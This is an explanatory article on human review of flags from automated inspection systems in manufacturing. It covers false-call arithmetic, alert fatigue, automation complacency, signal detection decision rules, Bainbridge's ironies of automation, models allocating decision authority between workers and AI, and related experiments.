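# Human Oversight of Automated Inspection: Alert Fatigue, Inspector Skill and Accountability for Flagged Units

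## How a flagged unit is decided, and what can go wrong

Automated inspection uses cameras, X-ray machines or other sensors, along with software, to check goods. Manufacturers use it on circuit boards, castings, fabric and vials, and airports and hospitals run similar systems on baggage and medical images. In many installations, the software flags items that look wrong, and a person at a nearby station decides what happens to each one.

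The inspector is there because the software passes some defective items and flags some good ones. The inspector also makes mistakes, and these are tied to the software's. How an engineer has tuned the system affects how many items reach the station, how many of them are really defective, and where on each one the inspector looks first.

Here, a *unit* is one item that goes through inspection. A *flag* is a signal from an automated inspector that a unit may be defective. A *flagging system* is any automated inspector that issues flags, whether it uses fixed rules or a model trained on examples. The *reviewer* is the person who accepts a flagged unit, sends it for rework or rejects it.

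### From camera to verdict

*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes how circuit boards go through automated optical inspection (AOI), the standard camera check in electronics, after their components are soldered on. A camera photographs the board, and software turns the image into measurements, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated. A test engineer sets the acceptable values for each measurement and revises them from time to time. If every solder joint falls within the limits, the board moves to the next process step. Otherwise, it goes to a manual inspection station, where an operator looks at it and often finds nothing wrong.

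That system runs on fixed rules. Many trained models instead give each image a score for how far it departs from images of good units. Someone must then pick a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags the unit. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, favour detectors that output scores over ones that output only labels, because a factory can adjust the threshold to suit the product.

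The review may have more than one step. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) describes a real circuit-board line where an operator looks at each flagged solder pin and labels it "Good" or "Bad". A second operator then examines the "Bad" pins under a microscope and records either "False Scrap", meaning there is no defect, or "Not Possible to Repair". This second check can correct the label of a good pin marked "Bad", but not of a defective pin marked "Good", because only "Bad" pins go to the microscope. Yadav (2026), who works for a vendor of inspection systems, notes in *Reducing False Rejects Without Adding Line Complexity* that some plants scrap cleared parts instead of returning them to the line, depending on what rework would cost.

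A defect can get through at any point on this route. Blake, an engineer at a board manufacturer, went through the stages in *AOI for Process Control*, written when his industry had been using the technology for about ten years. At setup, someone may exclude an area from inspection by mistake or use a flawed board as the reference, in which case the system never flags that flaw on later boards. At scanning, a flaw may be too small for the optics, or an operator tired of false alarms may pick a setting that also suppresses real alarms. Even a correctly flagged board can go out with its defect if the repair is botched.

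The machine may also flag a defective unit but mark the wrong spot, an error called a *miscue*. A reviewer who checks only the marked spot will find sound metal and clear the unit. Blake saw miscues with ink marks and motorised viewing tables, and trained models can make them too. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, treats "the image was flagged" and "the highest-scoring spot touches the defect" as separate events that need separate measurement.

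### How machine and person divide the work

The most common arrangement in the factory literature is *flagged-only review*, in which the reviewer sees only the flagged units. The circuit-board lines above work this way, as does a German plant in a case study by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA's *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing (ID3)*. At the plant, an automated test first checks X-ray images of solder points for faults. A trained model then estimates whether each detected fault is real. Workpieces with a probable fault go to a separate workstation, where a worker tests them to confirm or dismiss the fault, while those with a probable false alarm get no manual test.

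In *assisted review*, the inspector sees every unit, along with the machine's score or a coloured map of where it found something odd. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes such a tool, which Szklarzewski, George and colleagues built for parts inspection at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Inspectors there used to open each image in a plain viewer and type their decisions into a spreadsheet. Now the software overlays a heatmap and proposes an outline for each suspected defect. The inspector accepts, rejects or redraws the outline, and still makes the final decision to accept or reject the part. Los Alamos makes specialised parts in small numbers, often one-offs, but a line that makes thousands of boards a shift could hardly have someone look at each one.

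In a *sampling audit*, the machine's decision stands, and people periodically inspect a sample of units to check whether the machine is still working. The closest published description is *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), which covers a robotic process with automatic checks and states that periodic human inspection is still necessary, especially for soldering failures and unforeseen anomalies.

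Mixed approaches also exist. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) uses two thresholds. The system treats low scores as normal and high scores as anomalous, and abstains on everything in between. For factories, *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) proposes automating routine decisions and leaving ambiguous ones to human experts. Reviewers then have fewer cases to decide, but all of them are hard.

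### Four outcomes and one threshold

When the system flags a defective unit, the flag is a *hit*, and when it flags a good unit, the flag is a *false call*. A good unit that the system does not flag is a *correct pass*. A defective unit that passes inspection is an *escape*, whether the system failed to flag it or the reviewer cleared it.

Suppose a line makes 10,000 boards with a *defect rate* (the share of all boards that are defective) of 1%, so that 100 are defective and 9,900 are good. The machine's *hit rate*, the share of defective units that it flags, is 95%. Its false-call rate, the share of good units that it flags, is 5%. It therefore flags 95 defective boards and misses 5. It also flags 495 good boards and correctly passes 9,405. The reviewer receives 590 boards, of which 95 are really defective, or about 16%. That last figure is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share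 of flags that fall on defective units. With defect rate *d*, hit rate *h* and false-call rate *f*,

PPV = *dh* / (*dh* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

When good boards outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, a machine that correctly classifies 95% of each sends its reviewer a pile in which about five boards out of six are fine. The 5% of good boards it wrongly flags far outnumber the defective boards it catches.

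A 5% false-call rate per board also requires the machine to make very few false calls per joint. The boards that Rao and colleagues describe have 128 components with 389 pins in total. If false calls occurred independently across pins, one false call in roughly 7,600 pins would be enough to flag 5% of good boards.

Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also produces more false calls. The middle row below is the example just given, and the rates in the other two rows are invented to show which way they move.

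| Threshold | Hit rate | False-call rate | Hits | Escapes | False calls | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 1% | 85 | 15 | 99 | 46% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Low | 99% | 15% | 99 | 1 | 1,485 | 6% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one prevents four escapes and adds 990 false calls, or about 250 extra reviews for each escape prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on the product. Wheat and colleagues contrast a missed bacterial contamination in food, which can put a customer in hospital, with a missed bubble in a coat of paint. They also point out that the layout of the line matters. A plant can keep false calls down if a second inspection will catch what the first one misses, but escapes matter more if passed units leave the system directly. Under flagged-only review, unflagged units do leave without a second look, which pushes engineers towards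 a low threshold.

In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026) tuned a lightweight first-stage screen for knitted fabric so that it flagged all 20 defective images in their test set, but it also flagged 113 of the 229 good ones. The flagged images go on to a heavier detector, and the paper presents the whole system as a triage tool that should not accept fabric by itself.

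An engineer with few defective samples can set the threshold from good units alone. Deng's procedure scores 150 good images and sets the threshold at the ninth-highest score. On average, 15 of those images belong to the highest-scoring tenth of all good units, and the chance that at least nine do is about 97%. If at least nine do, the threshold lies inside that top tenth and the false-call rate cannot exceed 10%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 good images. The guarantee no longer holds if the material or the lighting changes, and it covers only false calls. The calculation uses no defective units, so the hit rate at that threshold is unknown until someone measures it.

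### Why the flags get worse as the factory gets better

PPV depends on the defect rate as much as on the machine. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-call rate of 5%, half of all flags are real when the defect rate is 5%. That share falls to 16% at a defect rate of 1%, and to under 2%, or about one flag in 54, at 0.1%. Yet cutting the defect rate from 1% to 0.1% only reduces the reviewer's load from 590 boards to 509 per 10,000 inspected. To keep PPV at 16% through that improvement, engineers would also have to cut the false-call rate tenfold, to about 0.5%.

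Defect rates this low are common. Wheat and colleagues say that many mass-production problems have defect rates under 1%, and that the rate should be lowest at the end of the line, because earlier checks have already removed most bad units.

One remedy is to have a second model discard flags that look like false calls before they reach the reviewer. Pfab and Rothering set a target for such a filter that they consider realistic on a shop floor, which is to remove at least 40% of the false calls while discarding the flags on at most 1% of the real defects. On the 10,000 boards, that would spare the reviewer 198 good boards and raise PPV from 16% to 24%, but about one defective board would escape without reaching the reviewer.

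The same arithmetic shows a limit of reviewing only flagged boards. The reviewer can overturn flags but cannot add any, so the five defective boards that the machine missed still pass. If the reviewer recognises nine in ten of the real defects among the flagged boards, machine and person together stop about 86 of the 100 defective boards, fewer than the 95 that the factory would have stopped by rejecting every flagged board. The benefit of the review is that it can save up to 495 good boards from rejection. A sampling audit could find the machine's misses, but only slowly, because a random sample of 200 from the 9,410 boards that passed has about a one in ten chance of including any of the five.

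### Ignoring flags and trusting their absence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system. At an inspection station, *compliance* is how far the reviewer acts on a flag by treating the unit as defective. *Reliance* is how far the reviewer treats the absence of a flag as proof that the unit is good. A reviewer can have too little of one and too much of the other.

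*Alert fatigue* is a decline in a person's response to flags after many flags or many false calls. The part caused by false calls is called the *cry-wolf effect*. For example, a reviewer who has quickly glanced at the marked joint and pressed "good" on five boards in a row does the same on the sixth, which has a cracked joint. Blake blamed alert fatigue for most misses at this stage, but this was an engineer's impression, given without figures. The habit is easy to understand at a PPV of 16%, where a reviewer who cleared every flagged board without looking would be right 84% of the time.

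*Automation complacency* means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants. In assisted review, a complacent inspector sees no bright patch on the heatmap and approves the part without scanning the surface. Flagged-only review gives inspectors fewer chances to be complacent because they never see unflagged boards, but they can still fail to check the hundreds of unmarked pins on a flagged board.

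*Automation bias* is following a wrong machine decision, or missing a defect because the machine did not flag it. For example, an inspector scraps a sound casting because the screen shows red, or passes a scratched one because the screen does not. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat bias and complacency as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part. In practice, complacency is checking too little and bias is the wrong verdict that can result, so a complacent inspector makes no error on a day when the machine makes none.

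Alert fatigue leads people to ignore the machine, while complacency and bias lead them to trust it too much. Inspectors can develop both habits from the same 10,000 boards. Five flags in six are false, so experience gives inspectors reason to doubt a flag. Of the 9,410 boards without a flag, 9,405 are good, so skipping the check almost never causes a problem the inspector can see. The other five would show the risk, but they may turn up much later, in a customer's hands, and the inspector may never hear of them.

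*Deskilling*, the loss of the ability to inspect unaided after a period of inspecting with a machine, takes longer to appear. It would show when the system is down and an experienced inspector misses flaws she used to catch. EU-OSHA's case study predicts little deskilling at the German plant, because workers there still test the workpieces that the system sets aside, only less often. Its assessment is less confident for inexperienced workers, who could find the skill hard to acquire. Never acquiring the skill is not strictly deskilling, but it leaves the plant with the same lack of skill when the system fails.

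### Who decides, who is accountable, who is liable

The reviewer's verdict sends the unit onward or to scrap, but she seldom controls the conditions of that decision. In Pfab and Rothering's account, a test engineer sets the limits. At the German plant described by EU-OSHA, any adjustment needs a specialist with both the knowledge and the permission to make it, which not every operator has.

The *accountable* person must explain the outcome and put it right within the organisation. This might be the quality manager who approved the threshold and the staffing of the station. The *liable* party bears the legal consequences, such as compensation for an injury, and may be a company rather than an individual. If a reviewer clears a flagged board with a real fault and the finished device later burns someone, the reviewer made the decision, the quality manager has to explain why the station was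 sending her five good boards for every bad one, and the manufacturer may have to pay. If she scraps a good board instead, the loss usually stays inside the factory. Someone still has to account for the decision, but often no outsider has a claim.

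## What decision models predict about a reviewer

A reviewer looking at a flagged board can mistakenly scrap a good board or release a bad one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study radar operators, radiologists and inspectors, gives the decision rule that minimizes the average cost of those mistakes. Few people follow the rule exactly, but we can use it to measure how far a tired or overtrusting reviewer is from the best decision and how much that difference adds to the average cost.

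### The rule for rejecting a unit

Let *p* be the chance that a unit is defective before the reviewer examines it. The *likelihood ratio* of what she sees is the share of defective units that look that way divided by the share of good units that do. If a grainy solder joint turns up on 40% of defective boards and 2% of good ones, its likelihood ratio is 20. After she looks, the odds that the unit is defective are, by Bayes' rule, *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

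If she passes a defective unit, the factory bears the cost of an escape, including any compensation it ends up paying. If she rejects a good one, it bears the cost of a false reject. Rejecting is cheaper on average when the chance of a defect times the cost of an escape exceeds the chance of a good unit times the cost of a false reject. In terms of her evidence, she should reject when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [cost of a false reject / cost of an escape].

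On the line of 10,000 boards, the odds against a defect are 99 to 1 before inspection. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 19 (95% divided by 5%), which cuts those odds to about 5 to 1. If there is no flag, the odds rise by the same factor, to about 1,880 to 1. The last two columns show how strong the reviewer's own evidence must be before she rejects a board, for two assumptions about how many scrapped good boards are as bad as one escape.

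| Board | Odds against a defect | Ratio needed if an escape costs 10 boards | Ratio needed if an escape costs 50 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet inspected | 99 to 1 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Flagged | 5.2 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Not flagged | 1,881 to 1 | 188 | 38 |

Where the figure is below 1, she should reject the board unless her own inspection gives evidence that it is good. If an escape costs as much as 50 scrapped boards, that evidence must favour "good" by nearly ten to one before she clears a flagged board. Clearing every flagged board without inspection is cheaper than rejecting them all only if an escape costs less than about five scrapped boards.

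### When person and machine make the same mistakes

The table combines the flag with the reviewer's evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. This is valid only if the reviewer and the machine err independently. Among good boards and among defective boards alike, the reviewer must misjudge flagged ones no more often than unflagged ones.

Suppose a reviewer working alone rejects 90% of defective boards and 5% of good ones. If her errors are independent of the machine's, she rejects about 86 of the 95 flagged boards that are defective and 25 of the 495 that are good, so 78% of her rejects are defective. Now suppose the glare that caused the machine's false calls also misleads her, and she rejects 30% of those boards. She then rejects about 149 good boards, and only 37% of her rejects are defective. In assisted review, she would also find four or five of the five defective boards the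 machine missed if her errors were independent, but she may find none if those defects barely show on any image.

Some overlap between a reviewer's judgements and the software's is normal. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and a language model judge separately whether statements were true. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.200 on false statements and 0.133 on true ones. The overlap could well be larger at an inspection station, because the reviewer often looks at the same image that the software scored.

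People also tend to ignore the overlap. Radiologists in an earlier study by Agarwal and others did not account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI systems on information the person is not already looking at. For boards, that might be an X-ray image of joints the reviewer sees only from above.

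Without some structure of this kind, combining two opinions can backfire. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that "every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative". Roughly, a fixed rule for merging two probability estimates is safe in every case only if it always follows the same one of the two. A factory therefore needs to know how its reviewers' errors relate to its machine's, as well as how often each is wrong.

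### What the review step is worth

Without a reviewer, the factory could scrap all 590 flagged boards. If errors are independent, a reviewer who rejects 90% of true flags and clears 95% of false calls saves about 470 good boards but releases 9.5 defective ones. Before labour costs, review therefore saves money only if releasing a defective board costs less than scrapping about 50 good ones (470 divided by 9.5).

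If fatigue cuts her hit rate on true flags from 90% to 50%, she releases 47.5 defective boards instead, and the limit falls to about 10. A manager who counts only the good boards she saves would notice no change, because that number stays the same and the extra defective boards are shipped.

Labour costs lower the limit further. If examining one flagged board costs a tenth as much as scrapping a good one, the 590 reviews cost as much as 59 scrapped boards, and the limit drops from 50 to about 43. Once a review costs about 80% as much as scrapping a board, it cannot pay at all. Rarer defects raise the limit. At a defect rate of 0.1%, it rises to about 500 scrapped boards before labour, because the reviewer still has nearly 500 false calls to rescue but fewer than ten real defects to release by mistake. The financial case for a reviewer is therefore strongest on the lines where she sees the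 fewest real defects, provided her hit rate does not fall there.

The reviewer's performance depends on how well she can tell good boards from bad and on her threshold, the strength of evidence at which she rejects. If evidence from good and defective boards follows two bell curves of equal width, as textbook versions of the theory assume, she could lower her threshold until she rejected nearly 99% of true flags and cleared 75% of false calls. That threshold is the best she can choose if an escape costs as much as 50 good boards. It saves 374 good boards and adds about 1.2 escapes, for a net gain worth some 310 boards. At her original threshold, the net gain is roughly zero. That threshold would suit boards that no machine had inspected, so by keeping it she almost ignores the flag. Instructing her on when to reject could help this factory more than improving her ability to tell good boards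 from bad.

These calculations treat hit rates as constants. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*, which includes a model of the inspector in the design of sampling plans, notes that both kinds of inspection error change with the quality of incoming units, the complexity of the item and the type of fault. A plant that measures its reviewers when incoming quality is poor may therefore get the wrong limit for weeks when quality is better.

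### Why compliance and reliance move separately

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance follows from the same arithmetic. The rule starts from odds of about 5 to 1 against a defect after a flag, and 1,881 to 1 without one. Each figure depends mainly on a different type of machine error. If the false-call rate rises from 5% to 15%, the odds after a flag rise to almost 16 to 1, while the odds without a flag fall only slightly, to 1,683 to 1. If the hit rate falls from 95% to 85% instead, the odds after a flag hardly change, but the odds without one fall to 627 to 1.

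A reviewer who followed the rule would therefore comply less after false calls and rely less after misses. If a reviewer loses trust in the machine after one kind of error and does both, one of the two changes is an overreaction. A single questionnaire score for trust would mix the two responses, so a plant has to measure them separately.

The distinction came from an experiment in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students did a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, with a two-state warning light to help them. They partly adjusted to how valid the warning was, but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. They found these hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the thing being judged, as a coloured patch over the image of a solder joint does.

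Under flagged-only review, the reviewer never sees unflagged boards, so reliance on the system is total and not the reviewer's choice. By the rule, this can be a mistake. If an escape costs as much as 1,000 scrapped boards, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 is enough to reject even an unflagged board, but nobody on the line has the chance to look for it. The rule covers only the odds and the costs, which Meyer classes as normative factors. He also lists task factors and operator factors, and the cry-wolf effect belongs among these when a reviewer's compliance falls further than the odds justify. Trials with baggage screeners have measured such losses of compliance.

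### Why each further inspection finds less

An earlier inspection also changes the odds, as a flag does. Sylla (1993), in *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks*, looked for the best ways to combine a human inspector with a machine-vision system. The study started from a known weakness of reinspection, which is that detection falls with each successive stage. Inspection researchers call this the *fault rate effect*.

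The rejection rule predicts this even for inspectors who never tire. Suppose three inspectors work in sequence, each checking only the boards the previous one passed. All three can distinguish good boards from defective ones as well as the reviewer above, and each uses the best threshold for an escape cost of 50 boards. The first finds 89 of the 100 defective boards. Only 11 remain among about 9,460 good ones, so the second inspector's best threshold requires stronger evidence of a defect, and that inspector catches 69% of the 11, or seven or eight boards. The third catches 54% of the remaining defective boards, which is fewer than two. The example also assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent. If all three tend to overlook the same defects, such as hairline cracks, the second and third find even fewer.

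Sylla modelled the inspector as a *conservative* signal detector, which in decision research means someone who moves their threshold in the right direction when the odds change, but less far than the rule requires. A conservative reviewer of flagged boards should therefore still be too reluctant to reject, because a flag raises the chance of a defect from 1% to 16% and she has not lowered her threshold enough. Reviewing only flagged boards at least gives her a higher share of defective boards than reinspecting passed boards or auditing a sample would.

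The plant can also influence the threshold through rewards and penalties. *The Two-Inspector Problem*, an earlier paper about two human inspectors, used an optimisation program to set separate payoffs for each. One inspector might lose more for an escape and the other for a false reject. Sylla (2002) later compared arrangements of people and machines experimentally in *Experimental investigation of human and machine-vision arrangements in inspection tasks*. Standard signal detection models have no term for effort, however, so in the three-inspector example everyone is assumed to look as hard at the last board as at the first.

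### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined how the work left over after automation affects the person who does it. She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. In her account, designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks include monitoring a machine that the plant bought because it does the job better than the operator.

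Bainbridge gives several reasons why this supervision fails. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. The same is true of a flagging system. If dirt on the lens hides defects, the reviewer simply has fewer boards to examine, and the shift appears to have produced few defects. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted the failures of automatic systems to be obvious.

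The vigilance argument applies most strongly to an inspector in assisted review, who would see one defect in about 1,900 unflagged boards. Real defects appear far more often at the flagged-only station, at least until the defect rate becomes very low. Assisted review can also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

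She also argued that skill fades without use. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and she feared that the systems of her day depended on that experience, which later operators would not have. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. On a board line, inspectors could do the equivalent by checking one tray of boards a day with the software off.

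Not all of this applies to inspection. A process operator may need up to half an hour to build a mental picture of the plant before taking control, whereas a board reviewer can judge each unit on its own. Bainbridge also argued from other people's studies and from cases she knew, without quantifying her claims, so her paper indicates the direction in which attention and skill should change but not how much or how quickly.

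### Who should have the final say

Economists have treated the reviewer's attention as a choice. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give the final decision to a worker or to an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best action with probability *E* and otherwise has no recommendation. The harder the worker tries, the more likely she is to find out which action is best, but she dislikes effort and her favourite action may differ from the organisation's. For example, a reviewer might prefer to clear a doubtful board because a reject means paperwork.

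If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives her less reason to try. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". If the worker has the final say, she tries harder because effort always gives her a chance of getting the option she prefers. Even then, her effort drops as the AI improves, because the AI's choice becomes a better fallback.

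In the simplest version of the model, the burden of effort on the worker rises with the square of her effort. Suppose the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and its choice is worth half as much to the worker as her own favourite action. She then finds her favourite 60% of the time if she has authority and 20% of the time if the AI has it. Whether her extra effort justifies giving her authority depends on how closely her interests match the organisation's. If her favourite action is worth 90% as much to the organisation as its own, the organisation gets 86% of the best possible payoff when she decides and about 84% when the AI does. If her favourite is worth only 80% as much, the AI should decide.

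A better AI can leave the organisation worse off. In the same version, a worker without AI whose interests match the organisation's perfectly always finds the right action. If the final decision goes to an AI that succeeds half the time, she halves her effort, and together they find the right action only 75% of the time. The organisation may then prefer a deliberately weaker system, which Athey and colleagues call *unreliable AI*. With *antagonistic AI*, the worker keeps the final say, but the organisation biases the system towards actions she dislikes, so that she works to avoid having to accept its recommendation. The other two types in their scheme are *replacement AI*, which is good enough to decide by itself, and *augmentation AI*, which helps a well-aligned worker whose effort hardly responds to it.

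There is some evidence for the effect on effort, including an experiment described in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) in which recruiters with a better AI took less care. But the basic model fits a flagging system badly in one respect. Its AI either has the right answer or has none, so it never makes a false call, and a version with bias adds only recommendations that are worse for both sides. The reviewer on the example line takes less care for a different reason, which is that five flags in six are wrong. The model also treats the worker's incentives as fixed, although a plant can change them with bonuses, rotation or spot checks. Weakening the AI looks like an expensive remedy when the plant hasn't yet tried those.

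### When to automate, and whether to show the machine's view

Agarwal and colleagues decide which cases to automate without assuming how effort or trust works. They start with a machine that gives each case a *calibrated* probability, meaning that 16% of the boards it scores at 16% are defective. They then measure *V*, the share of correct decisions people make when the display shows a given probability. At a score of 90%, the machine alone would be right 90% of the time, so if people who see "90%" are right only 80% of the time, the plant should automate those cases. Where people do better than the machine, the plant should give them the cases.

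The shape of *V* also determines how much of the machine's score to show reviewers. If accuracy rises more and more steeply as the score moves from "uncertain" towards either extreme (a convex curve), reviewers do best when they see the exact score. If they make much less effort when the score is near an extreme, the curve can become concave, and hiding or blurring some scores may work better.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this method in two stages on an online fact-checking task, with GPT-4o supplying the scores. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's score every time. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they did well on different cases. Where the AI was at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. Where it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. The researchers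 used these results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested all five with new participants.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the AI's score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, hide the score on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, with the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
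| People decide everything, with one of three score levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, without the score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were accurate to within 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the machine. Once the machine handled the high-confidence cases, showing people the score on the rest added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people had to decide every case, showing the score added about 3.5 points, and a three-level signal worked as well as the exact number.

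People spent less effort when they saw a confident score, taking about 40% less time at a score of 100% than at 50%, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Most of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence in their own judgement. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier study showed the reverse pattern. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice. If so, trained inspectors may resemble the radiologists more than the online volunteers.

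In an August 2026 revision, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and kept the human results from 2024. The best arrangement still sent 13.9% of statements to people, but this raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over full automation. The researchers tested no new participants, so they had to assume that people would respond to a score from the new model as they did to the same score from the old one.

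A factory would have to repeat the measurement with its own costs. The fact-checking study counted both kinds of error equally, and under that objective a board with a 16% chance of being defective should pass automatically. If an escape costs as much as 50 scrapped boards, a machine acting alone should reject anything above about 2%. The method can account for such costs, but it needs graded scores, and many stations show the reviewer only a flag. About a third of the study's statements were false, while one board in a hundred is defective on the example line. The median session in the study's first stage lasted 44 minutes. Participants learned the right answer after every statement, but a reviewer on a production line may go months without hearing about a board she should have rejected.

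## Laboratory and online experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which items are defective and can count every miss, including those a factory would discover months later or never. But the conditions are artificial. Most participants are students who work for about an hour, and the items they inspect are defective far more often than those on a production line.

### Long watches and rare defects

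People who watch for occasional events detect fewer of them as the session goes on. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement* and have measured it in people who guard computer networks against intrusion, supervise semi-automated trains and monitor industrial processes. The work is monotonous but demands continuous attention. Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from such research.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, an artificial version of a baggage X-ray. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that an image had no tool. In assisted review on the example line, 1% of the boards an inspector sees are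 defective. If she behaved like these participants, she would miss about 23 more of the 100 defective boards than if half the boards were defective. A reviewer who sees only flagged boards, 16% of them defective, falls between the two conditions.

Two changes in behaviour seem to explain the effect. According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people who search for rare targets demand stronger evidence before they report one, so both their hits and their false alarms fall. They also give up sooner when they have found nothing in an image. The rejection rule also requires stronger evidence when defects are rare, but it does not predict the defects that people miss by stopping early.

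Some of these misses come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) describes participants who knew that a target was present but had already pressed the key for "absent". When participants could correct their last response, they fixed many of these mistakes. A board station could similarly hold each cleared board for a few seconds so that the reviewer could change the decision, although this would catch only defects the reviewer had noticed.

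The frequency of each type of defect matters too. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed data from Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players were especially likely to miss items that hardly ever appeared, apparently because they had adjusted their search to how often they saw each item. A reviewer who finds solder bridges every day could therefore overlook a type of crack that appears twice a year.

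### Complacency under a consistent machine

People in these search tasks looked for everything themselves, whereas Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people whose machine did most of the detecting. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had described the design in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

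Twenty-four adults ran a flight simulation on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the fuel tanks by hand, while software watched four gauges for malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. For some participants the software always caught 14 of them (87.5%), and for others it always caught nine (56.25%). In a third condition it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. After that the computer fixed the fault anyway, so a participant who had missed it might never find out.

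In a two-hour experiment, people tried to catch what detection software missed. The software's detection rate was constant for one group and varied for the other. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was catching far fewer of the misses than the variable group. The share of misses caught by the variable group passed 80% after the fourth ten-minute block, while the constant group's share stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped detecting anything. The constant group then improved, but still did worse than the variable group.

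Complacency did not differ significantly between the constant rates of 87.5% and 56.25%. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the machine's consistency had caused the complacency, rather than its quality, at least within that range. But with 24 people spread over the conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of quality.

The complacency also depended on having other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected the software's misses very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. In the main experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, so participants looked away from the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

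A factory's flagging system resembles the constant condition, since its error rates stay roughly the same until somebody changes the settings. The inspector most at risk is one who does assisted review while also loading trays and filling in forms. The single-task result is more encouraging for inspectors who only inspect, although it comes from sessions much shorter than a shift.

### Sharing the search

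Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues at Clemson University studied how people and computers should divide inspection work. *Evaluation of best system performance* (2003) compared a human inspector working alone, a computer that searched while a person decided, and a person and computer that both searched and decided. The shared arrangement performed best. It resembles assisted review, while leaving the search to the computer resembles flagged-only review, in which the inspector cannot catch defects the machine misses.

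Jiang and colleagues also varied how readily the computer reported a defect. Results were most accurate with a system that was "risky" in the signal detection sense, meaning that it flagged defects on weak evidence. This supports a low threshold when a person checks the flags, as long as the extra false calls stay manageable.

In *Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system*, Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues (2004) found that the kind of error a system made, misses or false alarms, also affected how much people trusted it. They suggest that designers could use trust ratings, together with the system's properties, to predict which tasks people will leave to the machine.

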